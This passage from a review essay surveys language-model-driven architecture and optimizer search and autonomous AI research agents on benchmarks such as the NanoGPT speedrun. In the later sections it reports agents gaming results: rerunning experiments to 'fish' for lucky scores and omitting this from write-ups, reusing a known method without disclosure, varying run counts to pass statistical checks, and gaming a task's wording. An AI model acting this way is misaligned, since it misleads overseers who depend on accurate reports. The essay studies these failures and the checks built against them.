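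With exponents of 0.050 and 0.060, the saving grows as $C_2^{0.2}$, so a millionfold increase in compute makes it about 16 times larger.

Progress at GPT-2's size seems to have been slower than in the field as a whole. Two analyses cited by METR, including Gundlach's, estimate that computational efficiency at that size improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. A contest at a fixed small size cannot show whether a design will improve faster with scale. The community learned how Muon performs at larger scales because other teams later tested it on much larger models.

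These studies also make it harder to credit progress to the number of researchers. If one change of architecture produced most of the gain, then thousands of other published ideas contributed little. The overall totals fit two explanations equally well: a few people may have had unusual insight, or large gains may be rare and someone finds one only after many others have failed.

### An explanation or a new name

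The view that the research community acts as a distributed search can be tested only if "search" means something more specific than trial and error. Otherwise, "search" is just another name for research. For example, a search that scores its candidates on the same images for years should overfit to those images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The lower scores therefore came mostly from slightly harder images. The community had overfitted much less than a simple search would have, perhaps because researchers reuse architectures on many other tasks and drop those that do badly.

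Viewing the research community as a distributed search corrects one unfair comparison. Papers on automated search report its compute but leave out the years of failed experiments behind the hand-designed baseline. METR's estimate covers a small part of that work.

Viewing the research community as a distributed search explains why human designs lead only if the lead comes from particular features of that search. For example, researchers are free to change any part of the program, and other teams test their designs at larger sizes. Engineers can build some of these features into an automated search. The search that found Lion tested its candidates at increasing sizes, but it could not add new functions to its list. If an automated search had all these features and the same budget as human researchers, and still did much worse, the human lead would have to come from better judgment about what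 to try.

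## Language models that write new architectures and optimizers

A language model writes ordinary code, so it is not limited to a list of functions as the search that found Lion was. Its training data also include much of the published research on what people have tried. Researchers have therefore used language models in evolutionary searches to write the changes that earlier programs made at random.

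### Evolution with a language model

The search keeps a pool of programs with their scores. In each round, it picks a parent program, puts its code into a prompt along with the goal and some earlier results, and asks the language model for an edit. A human-written evaluation script then runs the new program, for example by training a small network with it, and adds the program and its score to the pool. The language model's weights stay the same throughout. Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So applied this method to architectures in 2023 in a system called EvoPrompting. David So had earlier led the searches that produced the Evolved Transformer and Primer.

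A search that always picks the best program soon gets stuck with variations on one idea. Lu, Sun and Lin (2026), in *RSI-Opt*, evolve instructions and code for an agent that adjusts optimizers, and they choose parent $p$ with probability

$$P(p)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{1+n_p}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(s_p-\tilde s)}} ,$$

where $s_p$ is the parent's score, $\tilde s$ the median score in the pool, $n_p$ the number of children the parent already has, and $\lambda$ a constant. With $\lambda=1$, a parent that scores 2 above the median and has three children gets a weight of 0.22. A parent at the median with no children gets 0.50, so the search is more than twice as likely to try it.

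Older architecture searches chose from a fixed set of operations, whereas a language model can write any layer that the programming framework can run. Unlike AutoML-Zero's random mutations, its edits usually make sense because the model draws on prior knowledge, but they tend to resemble designs common in its training data. Scoring an architecture still takes a training run, so the problems with proxy tasks remain.

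### AlphaEvolve and faster kernels

Google DeepMind published the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Gemini models propose edits to marked parts of a program, and automatic tests score the edited programs. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks on Google's TPUs, which made the multiplication kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also sped up a GPU kernel for attention by about 32 percent.

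These kernels compute the same functions as before, so neither the architecture nor the optimizer changed. They are also much easier to search for because a test can check a kernel's output and speed at full size, so gains don't have to transfer from a small model to a large one.

Google DeepMind researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions, allowing any Python function within a compute limit. This repeats the earlier search that found Swish, but without limiting candidates to a fixed list of parts. An activation function is still only a small part of an architecture.

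### ASI-Arch: 106 winners from 1,773 experiments

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) made a far larger claim for architectures, with a title that compares the work to the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016. The system, ASI-Arch, proposes new kinds of linear attention, writes the code, trains the models and uses the results to choose what to try next. In 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, it produced 106 designs that the paper describes as state of the art.

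Each experiment took about 11 GPU-hours on average, so the models had to be small. The team searched with models of about 20 million parameters and retested promising designs at about 340 million. Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in most of its layers, has more than 8,000 times as many parameters as the larger test models. The experiments therefore do not show whether the new designs would keep any lead at the sizes where laboratories use linear attention.

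In a forum discussion of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, one commenter objected that the designs all performed similarly and that the best ones probably just had lucky scores. If all 1,773 designs were equal to the human-designed baseline and their measured scores varied randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best would score about $3.4\sigma$ above the baseline, and the top 106 would all be at least about $1.5\sigma$ above it. Retesting at a larger size removes some of this luck, because each new run has new noise. But to confirm a small lead, a team would have to train both the winner and the baseline several times.

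The same objection applies to the paper's "scaling law for scientific discovery", in which more computation yields more breakthroughs. If a fixed share of designs beat the record by luck, the number of apparent breakthroughs would also rise steadily with the number of experiments.

### What the model adds and what the search adds

Other teams have tried to separate the language model's contribution from that of conventional search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the model first designs networks by itself. In each round it proposes up to eight networks, each with a training recipe, then receives their scores and summarizes what worked. After at most 160 networks, it builds a search space around the best one, and an evolutionary algorithm searches that space. The paper uses 17 small tasks, ranging from predicting the result of a chess game to modeling how fluid flows through porous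 material.

The complete system beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but the model's own best network had already done so on 10. The model's proposals improved quickly and then leveled off, and at that point switching to evolution often worked better than asking for more. The team repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds on six tasks.

| Task | Average error of the model's best network | After evolution |
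|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled images | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Chess results | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Identifying languages | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 |

The gains on the first three tasks are statistically significant, but on the others evolution made the average slightly worse. The alternatives the model supplied also affected the outcome. For fluid flow, three language models all started from the Fourier neural operator, a known type of network. Evolution improved only the version whose search space included a substantially different way to build the central layers.

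Random search and evolution did about equally well in these spaces, each winning on three of the six tasks. The choice of space mattered more than the search method. On tiled images, random search over 160 networks in the model's space reached an error of 11.3 percent. In einspace, a much broader space defined by a human-written grammar, random search over 1,000 networks had an error of 69.1 percent. This fits the view of Xie and colleagues that most of the design knowledge is in the rules that generate candidates, and it suggests that a language model can supply some of that knowledge.

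The language model had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it built its search space around a network that already worked well and also chose the training recipe. The team retrained the system's final networks with einspace's recipe, and the networks still beat the best einspace designs on four of six tasks. For tiled images, the error rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent, still far below einspace's 37.2, so the architecture accounts for most of the lead. For spherical images, it rose from 38.7 to 58.8 percent, against 66.4 for einspace, so most of the lead came from the recipe.

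Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that the language model should make far fewer decisions. Their system, LLMasTool, collects 1,422 components from public code libraries and represents each network as a tree of components and settings. An algorithm chooses the kind of edit, and often also where to make it and which component to use. The language model then fills in the details so that the edited network runs.

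To decide which kind of edit to try, the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution for each kind, which describes its likely success rate. After $a$ successes and $b$ failures, the mean of this distribution is

$$\frac{1+a}{2+a+b} .$$

The algorithm draws a random value from each distribution and tries the edit with the highest value. An edit that has worked 3 times in 10 has a mean of 0.33. An untried edit has a mean of 0.50 and a wide spread, so it can be selected too.

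Yoshimura and colleagues added the parts of the system one after another. Each search produced 100 networks, each trained for one epoch on 100 ImageNet classes.

| How the search made its changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network, a small MobileNetV3 | 24.2% |
| Model writes code freely | 28.6% |
| Model chooses an edit to the tree | 33.4% |
| Algorithm sets the direction, and prompts tell the model to follow its own knowledge or to go against it | 34.0% |
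| Some prompts also leave the model very little choice | 36.2% |
| The search can also repeat kinds of edit that worked before | 38.9% |
| The search also learns which kinds of edit and prompt succeed | 40.8% |

When the model planned its own edits, progress stalled early, which Yoshimura and colleagues attribute to its tendency to favor familiar patterns. But the model had only 8 billion parameters. A stronger one might need less guidance, since the model in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* worked mostly on its own. Training for one epoch also favors networks that learn quickly at the start.

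The collected components had as large an effect as any of these changes. When the full system could use only basic PyTorch components and those of the starting network, accuracy fell from 40.8 to 33.2 percent. Much of LLMasTool's success therefore came from recombining layers that people had invented.

LLMasTool's results also show how much searching a fixed set of networks can limit accuracy. NAS-Bench-201 is a table of small networks, similar to NAS-Bench-101. The best network in the table has 73.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. After trying 500 networks, LLMasTool found one outside the table that reached 77.8 percent within the same limits on size and computation.

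### When changing the architecture helps

Language models usually change the architecture and the training recipe together, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, separated the two effects by running one kind of agent that could change anything in the training program and another that could change only settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Each agent made about 100 attempts per run, and a third group of runs tried random architectures. The 3,106 experiments used Transformers with about 8.6 million parameters, each trained for five minutes on one GPU.

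On English text, the default design had a loss of 1.153 bits per byte. An agent that could only tune settings lowered it to 1.147, and the unrestricted agent lowered it to 1.123, so changes to the architecture account for about 81 percent of the gain. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as short strings of characters, the tuning agent lowered the loss from 0.596 to 0.581, while the unrestricted agent reached only 0.586. The difference between these final losses was not statistically significant, but the tuning agent improved significantly faster. Wijaya concludes that the default architecture was already nearly good enough for such simple strings, so attempts to change it were wasted. On protein sequences, all the methods ended within 0.3 percent of each other.

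The agents found different architectures for each kind of data, yet all 41 changes that Wijaya tested carried over to the other kinds with losses rising by less than 1 percent. This is a loose test because the gains were small. One percent of the SMILES loss is more than half of the unrestricted agent's total gain on SMILES. The changes that helped everywhere included familiar ones, such as gated feed-forward layers and sharing keys and values between attention heads. Agents that recover known good ideas don't advance the field, though they can be useful to someone with an outdated design.

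The unrestricted language-model agent improved significantly faster than random architecture search on SMILES, but the difference on English text was not significant, with only three to five runs per method. These experiments also provide little evidence about larger models. For 20 architectures trained on SMILES for both five minutes and two hours, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.54.

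### Rewriting the optimizer during training

All these searches use many training runs to find one fixed design. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent change the optimizer during a single run. Their system, OPAL, gives Claude Opus 5.5 two programs to edit. One takes measurements the agent chooses, such as how often the gradients in a layer reverse direction, and the other calculates every weight update. The agent can change the update rule or the learning rate for any group of weights while training continues.

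The clearest comparison used a language model with 125 million parameters trained on Amharic text. The standard recipe, untuned for Amharic, reached 83.48 bits per sentence (lower is better). OPAL started from that recipe and reached 81.11. Trying four learning rates with ordinary AdamW was slightly better, at 80.89. When OPAL started from this tuned recipe, it reached 80.73, a gain of only 0.2 percent. OPAL therefore achieved most of the benefit of tuning in one run instead of four, but added little to a recipe that was already tuned.

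It also improved two image generators, lowering the FID of one, LightningDiT, from 5.15 to 4.33. Near the start of the LightningDiT run, the agent moved most of the weight matrices from AdamW to Muon, so much of the gain could have come from a better human-designed optimizer rather than from reacting to events during training. The gains were smallest on the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, where many people had already tuned the recipe.

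An experiment with corrupted data gives better evidence that reacting during a run can help. Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into CIFAR-10 training without telling the agent. OPAL's test accuracy fell by 50 points in the first stretch and 66 in the second. The agent then wrote and adjusted a rule to hold back batches with unusually high losses. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth, while optimizers with fixed protection against large gradients lost between 28 and 76 points each time.

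The agent adds little to the cost of training. For LightningDiT, about 100 decisions cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the GPUs. Training took 1 to 14 percent longer if it continued while the agent made decisions, but 1.3 to 4.4 times as long if it paused. The bigger weakness is that Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so small differences could be due to chance. OPAL also cannot yet handle models whose weights are split across many GPUs, as those of large language models are.

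To test how much the later decisions add, Lu and colleagues built a similar agent and compared three versions of it. The first made up to 20 decisions, the second made only one, and the third replayed the first change from a full run and then made no further changes to the optimizer. They also used the evolutionary search described earlier to improve the agent's instructions and give it a library of code. Scores are the average improvement over each task's original recipe, in standard deviations of that recipe's results across random seeds.

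| What the agent could do | Plain agent, three evolution tasks | Plain agent, three other tasks | Evolved agent, three evolution tasks | Evolved agent, three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change only, replayed | 10.7 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| One decision | 9.4 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| Up to 20 decisions | 10.5 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 8.2 |

Tuning only the learning rate scored 3.5 on the evolution tasks and 0.5 on the others, so the agents did more than tune the learning rate. On the evolution tasks, the first change alone did as well as the full run, so choosing a better optimizer at the start would have been enough. That optimizer was often Muon, which appeared in 35 percent of the plain agents' final programs and 79 percent of the evolved agents'. Later changes helped on the other three tasks.

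Evolving the instructions also led to benchmark overfitting. The score on the evolution tasks kept rising, from 10.5 to 14.3. On the other three tasks, it peaked at 9.8 after one generation and ended at 8.2, below the plain agent's 8.7. The same instructions helped a weaker agent based on GPT-5.5, raising its score on those three tasks from 1.2 to 6.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that the accumulated advice makes up for a weaker model's poor choices but can interfere with a good strategy.

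### Code layers

The company doubleAI extended this approach from the optimizer to the architecture. Its paper *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network during training, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and writes a short program to do that job. The program becomes a new layer, called a code layer. Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer. Gradient descent could not add this layer, because it only adjusts existing weights in small steps.

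One test used CLRS-Text, a set of problems in which a model must carry out classical algorithms such as sorting. A Transformer learned to solve problems of the sizes in its training data but often failed on sizes in between, even after training for twice as long. Code layers raised accuracy on those in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent. This is probably an easy case for the method, since an exact program works at any size and a language model can write many textbook algorithms from memory. Using code layers this way also builds in domain knowledge, which Sutton warned against, although here an AI system supplied it.

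In another test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it worked on. A code layer that reads the model's internal states raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, from 64 to 71 percent. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so the gain amounts to a handful of problems. doubleAI reported these results itself and calls them early signs. Other teams would need to repeat them on ordinary language tasks, where no short program gives the right answer.

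## Agents that run the whole research loop

In most of the searches described so far, people wrote the loop and the language model filled in one part of it. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps with little or no human help, can take over the rest. It chooses what to try, edits the training program, runs it and uses the result to decide what to do next. In 2026 several groups let such agents work for days on training small language models, and the agents improved the training programs. It is less clear whether they invented methods or only tuned and combined known ones, which would improve human designs but not replace them.

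### The autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is the best-known simple example of such an agent. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Karpathy cut a training script for one GPU down to about 630 lines and let agents edit it over hundreds of unattended experiments. The data and the evaluation metric stay fixed, and the agent keeps a change only if it improves that metric. Karpathy reported that the agents improved both the architecture and the settings.

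This rule is easily fooled by noise. If a change does nothing and each version gets one fresh run, the change has an even chance of looking like an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) shows how small the accepted gains can be. Six agents ran experiments and three analyzed them, using training runs of 300 seconds on one GPU. The team of agents accepted seven changes, which fitted more training steps into the time, gave the model more parameters or improved the optimizer. One of the seven, a shorter attention window, lowered the loss by 0.00042 bits per byte, although the standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.001. The agents confirmed it with a second seed. To separate a difference $\delta$ from noise $\sigma$ by two standard errors, however, each version needs about

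$$n = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{0.002}{0.00042}\right)^2 \approx 45$$

runs. The gain may still be real, because the shorter window let the model take 2.2 percent more steps in the same time.

### Two weeks with access to human work

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a much larger test on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which counts the training steps needed to reach the target loss and ignores time. Two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks in May. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Claude Code got the count down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

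Much of what went into those results came from other contestants' public submissions, which both agents could read. Working separately at first, Claude Code reached 3,100 steps and Codex 3,296. Both final programs relied on Contra-Muon, a contestant's variant of Muon, and used SOAP for some of the weight matrices. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and it then looked at the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

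In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

That failure is weaker evidence about creativity than it seems, because the agents were also poor at testing new ideas. They often tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents dropped Shampoo and SOAP too early in the first phase for this reason, and SOAP later became part of both final programs. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. It also took about 74 hours to get from NorMuon, which normalizes Muon's update after the Newton–Schulz iteration, to MuonEq, which normalizes it before.

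The agents also needed a fair amount of supervision. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the contest's rules or got stuck on one method. In one early intervention, they explained that the goal was to keep beating each new record, not just to get below 3,500 steps. In the first phase, Claude Code spent about 22 hours idle after deciding it had finished. Both agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Claude Code thoroughly pruned them near the end, it saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

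### Eighteen models without the internet

For its next experiment, in August 2026, Prime Intellect cut off the internet, partly because the earlier agents had leaned so heavily on other people's submissions. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run with eight H200 GPUs. The agents received the training script and a rulebook and knew that a better method existed. They started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600 steps, in a submission that the contest had not yet accepted. If an agent gets down to $s$ steps, the share of the gap it has closed is

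$$\frac{3290-s}{3290-2600} .$$

Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which gives $564/690$, or 81.7 percent. The table shows a selection from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* and the accompanying article.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
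| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 days |

The percentages may slightly understate what the agents did. The contest accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. If the human record also needed 40 more steps under that check, Fable 5's share would be about 87 percent.

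To claim a result, an agent had to train its program eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a program whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. An average of eight runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt8$, where $\sigma$ is that of a single run, and a normal variable falls 3.09 standard deviations below its mean about once in a thousand times. The margin therefore implies

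$$\sigma\approx\frac{0.00141\,\sqrt8}{3.09}\approx0.0013 ,$$

close to the figure in ClassicLarry's record on the main track. The odds apply to each attempt, so an agent that submitted 50 such programs would have a 5 percent chance of a lucky pass. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had varied it to get through the statistical test. A separate language model also audited every run hourly. Prime Intellect switched it off after hundreds of reports had turned up no cheating.

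The check controls the noise in a result, but the agents' progress also varied between runs. Two runs of the same model with the same software typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the table shows the best attempts, not typical ones. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank them. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps after a day, and about half of Fable 5's total improvement came later, in a run three times as long as Opus 5's. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 beat the other models whether Prime Intellect compared them at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

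None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents improved their step counts by scaling the gradient better, putting upper and lower limits on the sizes of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. All of these resemble published methods covered in the models' training data.

Fable 5 probably did not just remember the winning entries, however. Epoch AI, a research group, chose a paper from January 2026 for a different test because Fable 5 had not seen it, and the contestants' submissions that the agents had built on in May were newer than that paper. Fable 5 therefore probably had to work out for itself which known ingredients to combine, and at what settings.

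### What the strong models did differently

Prime Intellect reported that almost all the models came up with the same good ideas and differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising enough.

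The agents also retested old changes. A change that does nothing in one program may help after other parts have changed, and an old improvement can become useless. Opus 5 beat its previous best result by retuning the constant $\beta_2$, which it had already tested in an earlier version. Kimi K3 deleted two components from its best program after a new normalization step made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved it 31 steps.

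The best agents measured the noise as well. The rulebook gave an estimate that was slightly too large, and 62 of about 100 runs checked it instead of trusting it. In 42 of them, the agent also discovered that a program gives slightly different losses even when it runs twice on the same seed, because GPUs do not repeat their calculations exactly. This is useful because the noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds. Suppose the loss of recipe $r$ is

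$$\ell_r = L_r + s + h ,$$

where $L_r$ is its true average, $s$ is the effect of the seed and $h$ is the hardware noise. The difference between two recipes has variance $2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_h^2)$ when they run on different seeds, but only $2\sigma_h^2$ on a shared seed, provided that the seed shifts both losses equally. An agent that knows this can detect smaller gains with the same compute. Several rebuilt their testing procedures around it.

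Some models ran small simulations before using GPU time. Kimi K3 retuned the three constants in Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. The original constants leave the singular values between about 0.68 and 1.13 after six steps, while the new ones brought them all to within 0.001 of 1 in exact arithmetic. But the training loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890, so the agent dropped its hypothesis. The difference is small enough to be noise, though it is consistent with human researchers' finding that Muon gains little from greater accuracy.

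In another run, Kimi K3's version of SOAP had a very poor loss of 4.79. The agent reproduced the fault on a toy problem and found that the updates pointed almost at right angles to the gradient. It fixed the code and lowered the loss to 3.57, but this was still far worse than Muon's 3.31, and it gave up on SOAP. SOAP had helped both agents get their best results in May, so Kimi K3 probably abandoned a good method because its own version was still faulty. ClassicLarry had warned human contestants about this mistake, and even a fairly strong agent can make it.

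The software around the model seems to matter less than the model. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared Prime Intellect's own agent software with alternatives, using Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3. Models running on Prime Agent ran more experiments outside the training script, but any effect on their final results was small compared with the noise.

### Tests that tuning alone cannot pass

An agent can score well on the optimizer track by carefully combining known methods, which makes the track a poor test of invention. Intology, a company that builds research agents, tried to test more than this with *NanoGPT-Bench*, published in May 2026. It gave Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs, again without the internet, and compared their gains with five months of progress by the speedrun's human contestants. The agents recovered 9.3 percent of that progress and used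 most of their compute to tune settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex did, but tended not to implement them. The 9.3 percent figure is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 81.7 percent, because the models, time limits and measures of human progress were different.

Agents change the learning algorithm more often when they are given more time to think. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), only 8 percent of submissions changed it at the lowest level of reasoning effort, compared with 64 percent at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196 over the same range. Among the submissions that changed the algorithm, quality varied much less with effort, so agents' apparent inability to invent may partly reflect how rarely they try. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents also misjudge what is new. Claude Code repeatedly treated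 the cosine learning-rate schedule, standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. Agents in the same study began with varied ideas but narrowed their search during a run. After finding in the first hour that an activation function helped, an agent would often spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it.

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training technique, a way of training a finished language model further (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from the January 2026 paper mentioned above, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. By a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline, but it slowed training. At equal training time,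 and counting only the part of the method that the task allowed, it achieved 15 percent, and that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one scored higher, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own. Fable 5 could not do this in Prime Intellect's experiment, where a program it could not edit checked the average of exactly eight runs. The contrast suggests that agents' results are only as trustworthy as the checks people build around them, and people may not know how to build such a check for an open-ended research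 question.

Owen and Bye also report tests in which the model already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. No model matched the original paper, even when it had memorized the method or was given the text, so coming up with the idea is not the only obstacle.

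InnovationEval sets a high bar, because people publish the methods that work, and many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match one successful paper. It also covers only one task, which is outside architecture and optimizer design. However, a second study supports the same conclusion. In an experiment described by R&D World, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and open web access to work on the central questions of research papers that were not yet public. A further run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The papers' original researchers graded the work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the organizers list a lack of creativity and judgment among the agents' limitations.

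### The laboratories' figures and the pace of improvement

AI companies report more success, but on a different kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Task length is measured by how long a person would take. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed on 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

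In these tasks, a person has already decided what is worth doing. The tasks are also short by the standards of research. The speedrun records of the two contestants METR interviewed took six to twelve times as long on average. An agent that completes half of such tasks could speed up a researcher a good deal without being able to choose a research direction.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public tests of research ability are smaller than Prime Intellect's. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI, in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, reports a speedrun test that runs on one H100 for less than a day, and that in Anthropic's test the agent has to optimize a model on an ordinary processor.

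Newer models are clearly better at this work. On the optimizer track, Opus 4.8 had got down to 3,180 steps after a day of work, and Opus 5 had got down to 3,045. That gap is two and a half times the typical difference between two runs of the same model. Kimi K3 was 105 steps better than K2.7, also after a day and with the same agent software. But Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, although its run was much shorter, and GLM 5.3 set no record, while GLM 5.2 reached 3,150 steps with different software.

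A speedrun on CIFAR-10 shows a similar jump. The aim is to train a network to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible, and the fastest known program took 1.98 seconds on one A100 GPU. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve it. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a record but also exploited the wording of the task in ways that defeated its purpose.

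AI models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI R&D. A November 2026 METR review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. InnovationEval illustrates one reason: a test based on a published paper no longer measures invention once newer models have been trained on that paper.

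### Overfitting at speed, or an early crossover

Even if every speedrun result is correct, what the agents found may not be useful elsewhere. Prime Intellect's statistical check guards against lucky seeds, but not against programs that suit only this contest. All the runs used the same 124-million-parameter model, dataset and target loss. Some of what the agents found clearly exploits that setting. The May programs planned a learning-rate schedule of about 3,050 steps and reached the target about 100 steps before it ended, which helps when runs are judged only by how soon the loss falls below 3.28. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such a speedrun would scale up or be useful in real training. An agent that can make thousands of runs a week could overfit a benchmark much faster than people do.

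The case for an early crossover starts from how people made progress in the same contest. By METR's classification, they got most of the speed-up on the main track by importing and adapting existing methods. If most progress is of this kind, an agent that does it well does not need to invent much. Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record in under nine days, without access to the contestants' work, and got well below the record that Opus 4.7 had set three months earlier with that access. An agent's combination of optimizer parts might also carry over to larger models, as Muon did.

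The tests of invention support a narrower version of this view. Agents are becoming better than most people at choosing, combining and tuning parts that people have designed, but they have not yet invented a part of comparable importance. This suggests that they would overtake people at designing training recipes before architectures or optimizers. Even that depends on whether their improvements hold at larger scales, and none of these experiments retrained an agent's best program at a much larger size.

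Such a test would use a lot of compute. OpenRSI, a research community building a benchmark for agents, plans a pre-training task that goes from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One run will take 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, more GPU time than Prime Intellect's two agents used for all 10,000 of their runs in May.

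## Testing the explanations against the cases

A shortage of compute is one possible reason why automated design has not taken over, and simple arithmetic can check it.

### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a search takes compute $S$ and finds a design that saves a share $s$ of the compute in every later training run. If a run with the old design takes compute $c$, and people make $N$ such runs, the search pays for itself when

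$$S < s\,c\,N .$$

Primer, the language-model architecture that Google found by evolution, passes this test. David So and colleagues estimate that their search took $2.14\times10^{21}$ operations and that training a standard Transformer with 1.9 billion parameters took $2.96\times10^{22}$. Primer needed a third of that training compute to match the Transformer, so a single run saved about nine times what the search had used. A saving of about 7 percent would have offset the search. Against the improved T5, Primer at first saved only about a sixth of the compute, but a sixth of one 1.9-billion-parameter run is still 2.3 times what the search used.

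VeLO did far worse. Moudgil and colleagues put its meta-training at about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts at $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations. VeLO did not work well above about 600 million parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes $4.3\times10^{19}$ operations. If VeLO halved this, it would need about 145,000 runs to save as much compute as its meta-training used. VeLO also spares users from tuning, so if each project would otherwise have tuned Adam with 20 runs, about 3,700 projects would be enough.

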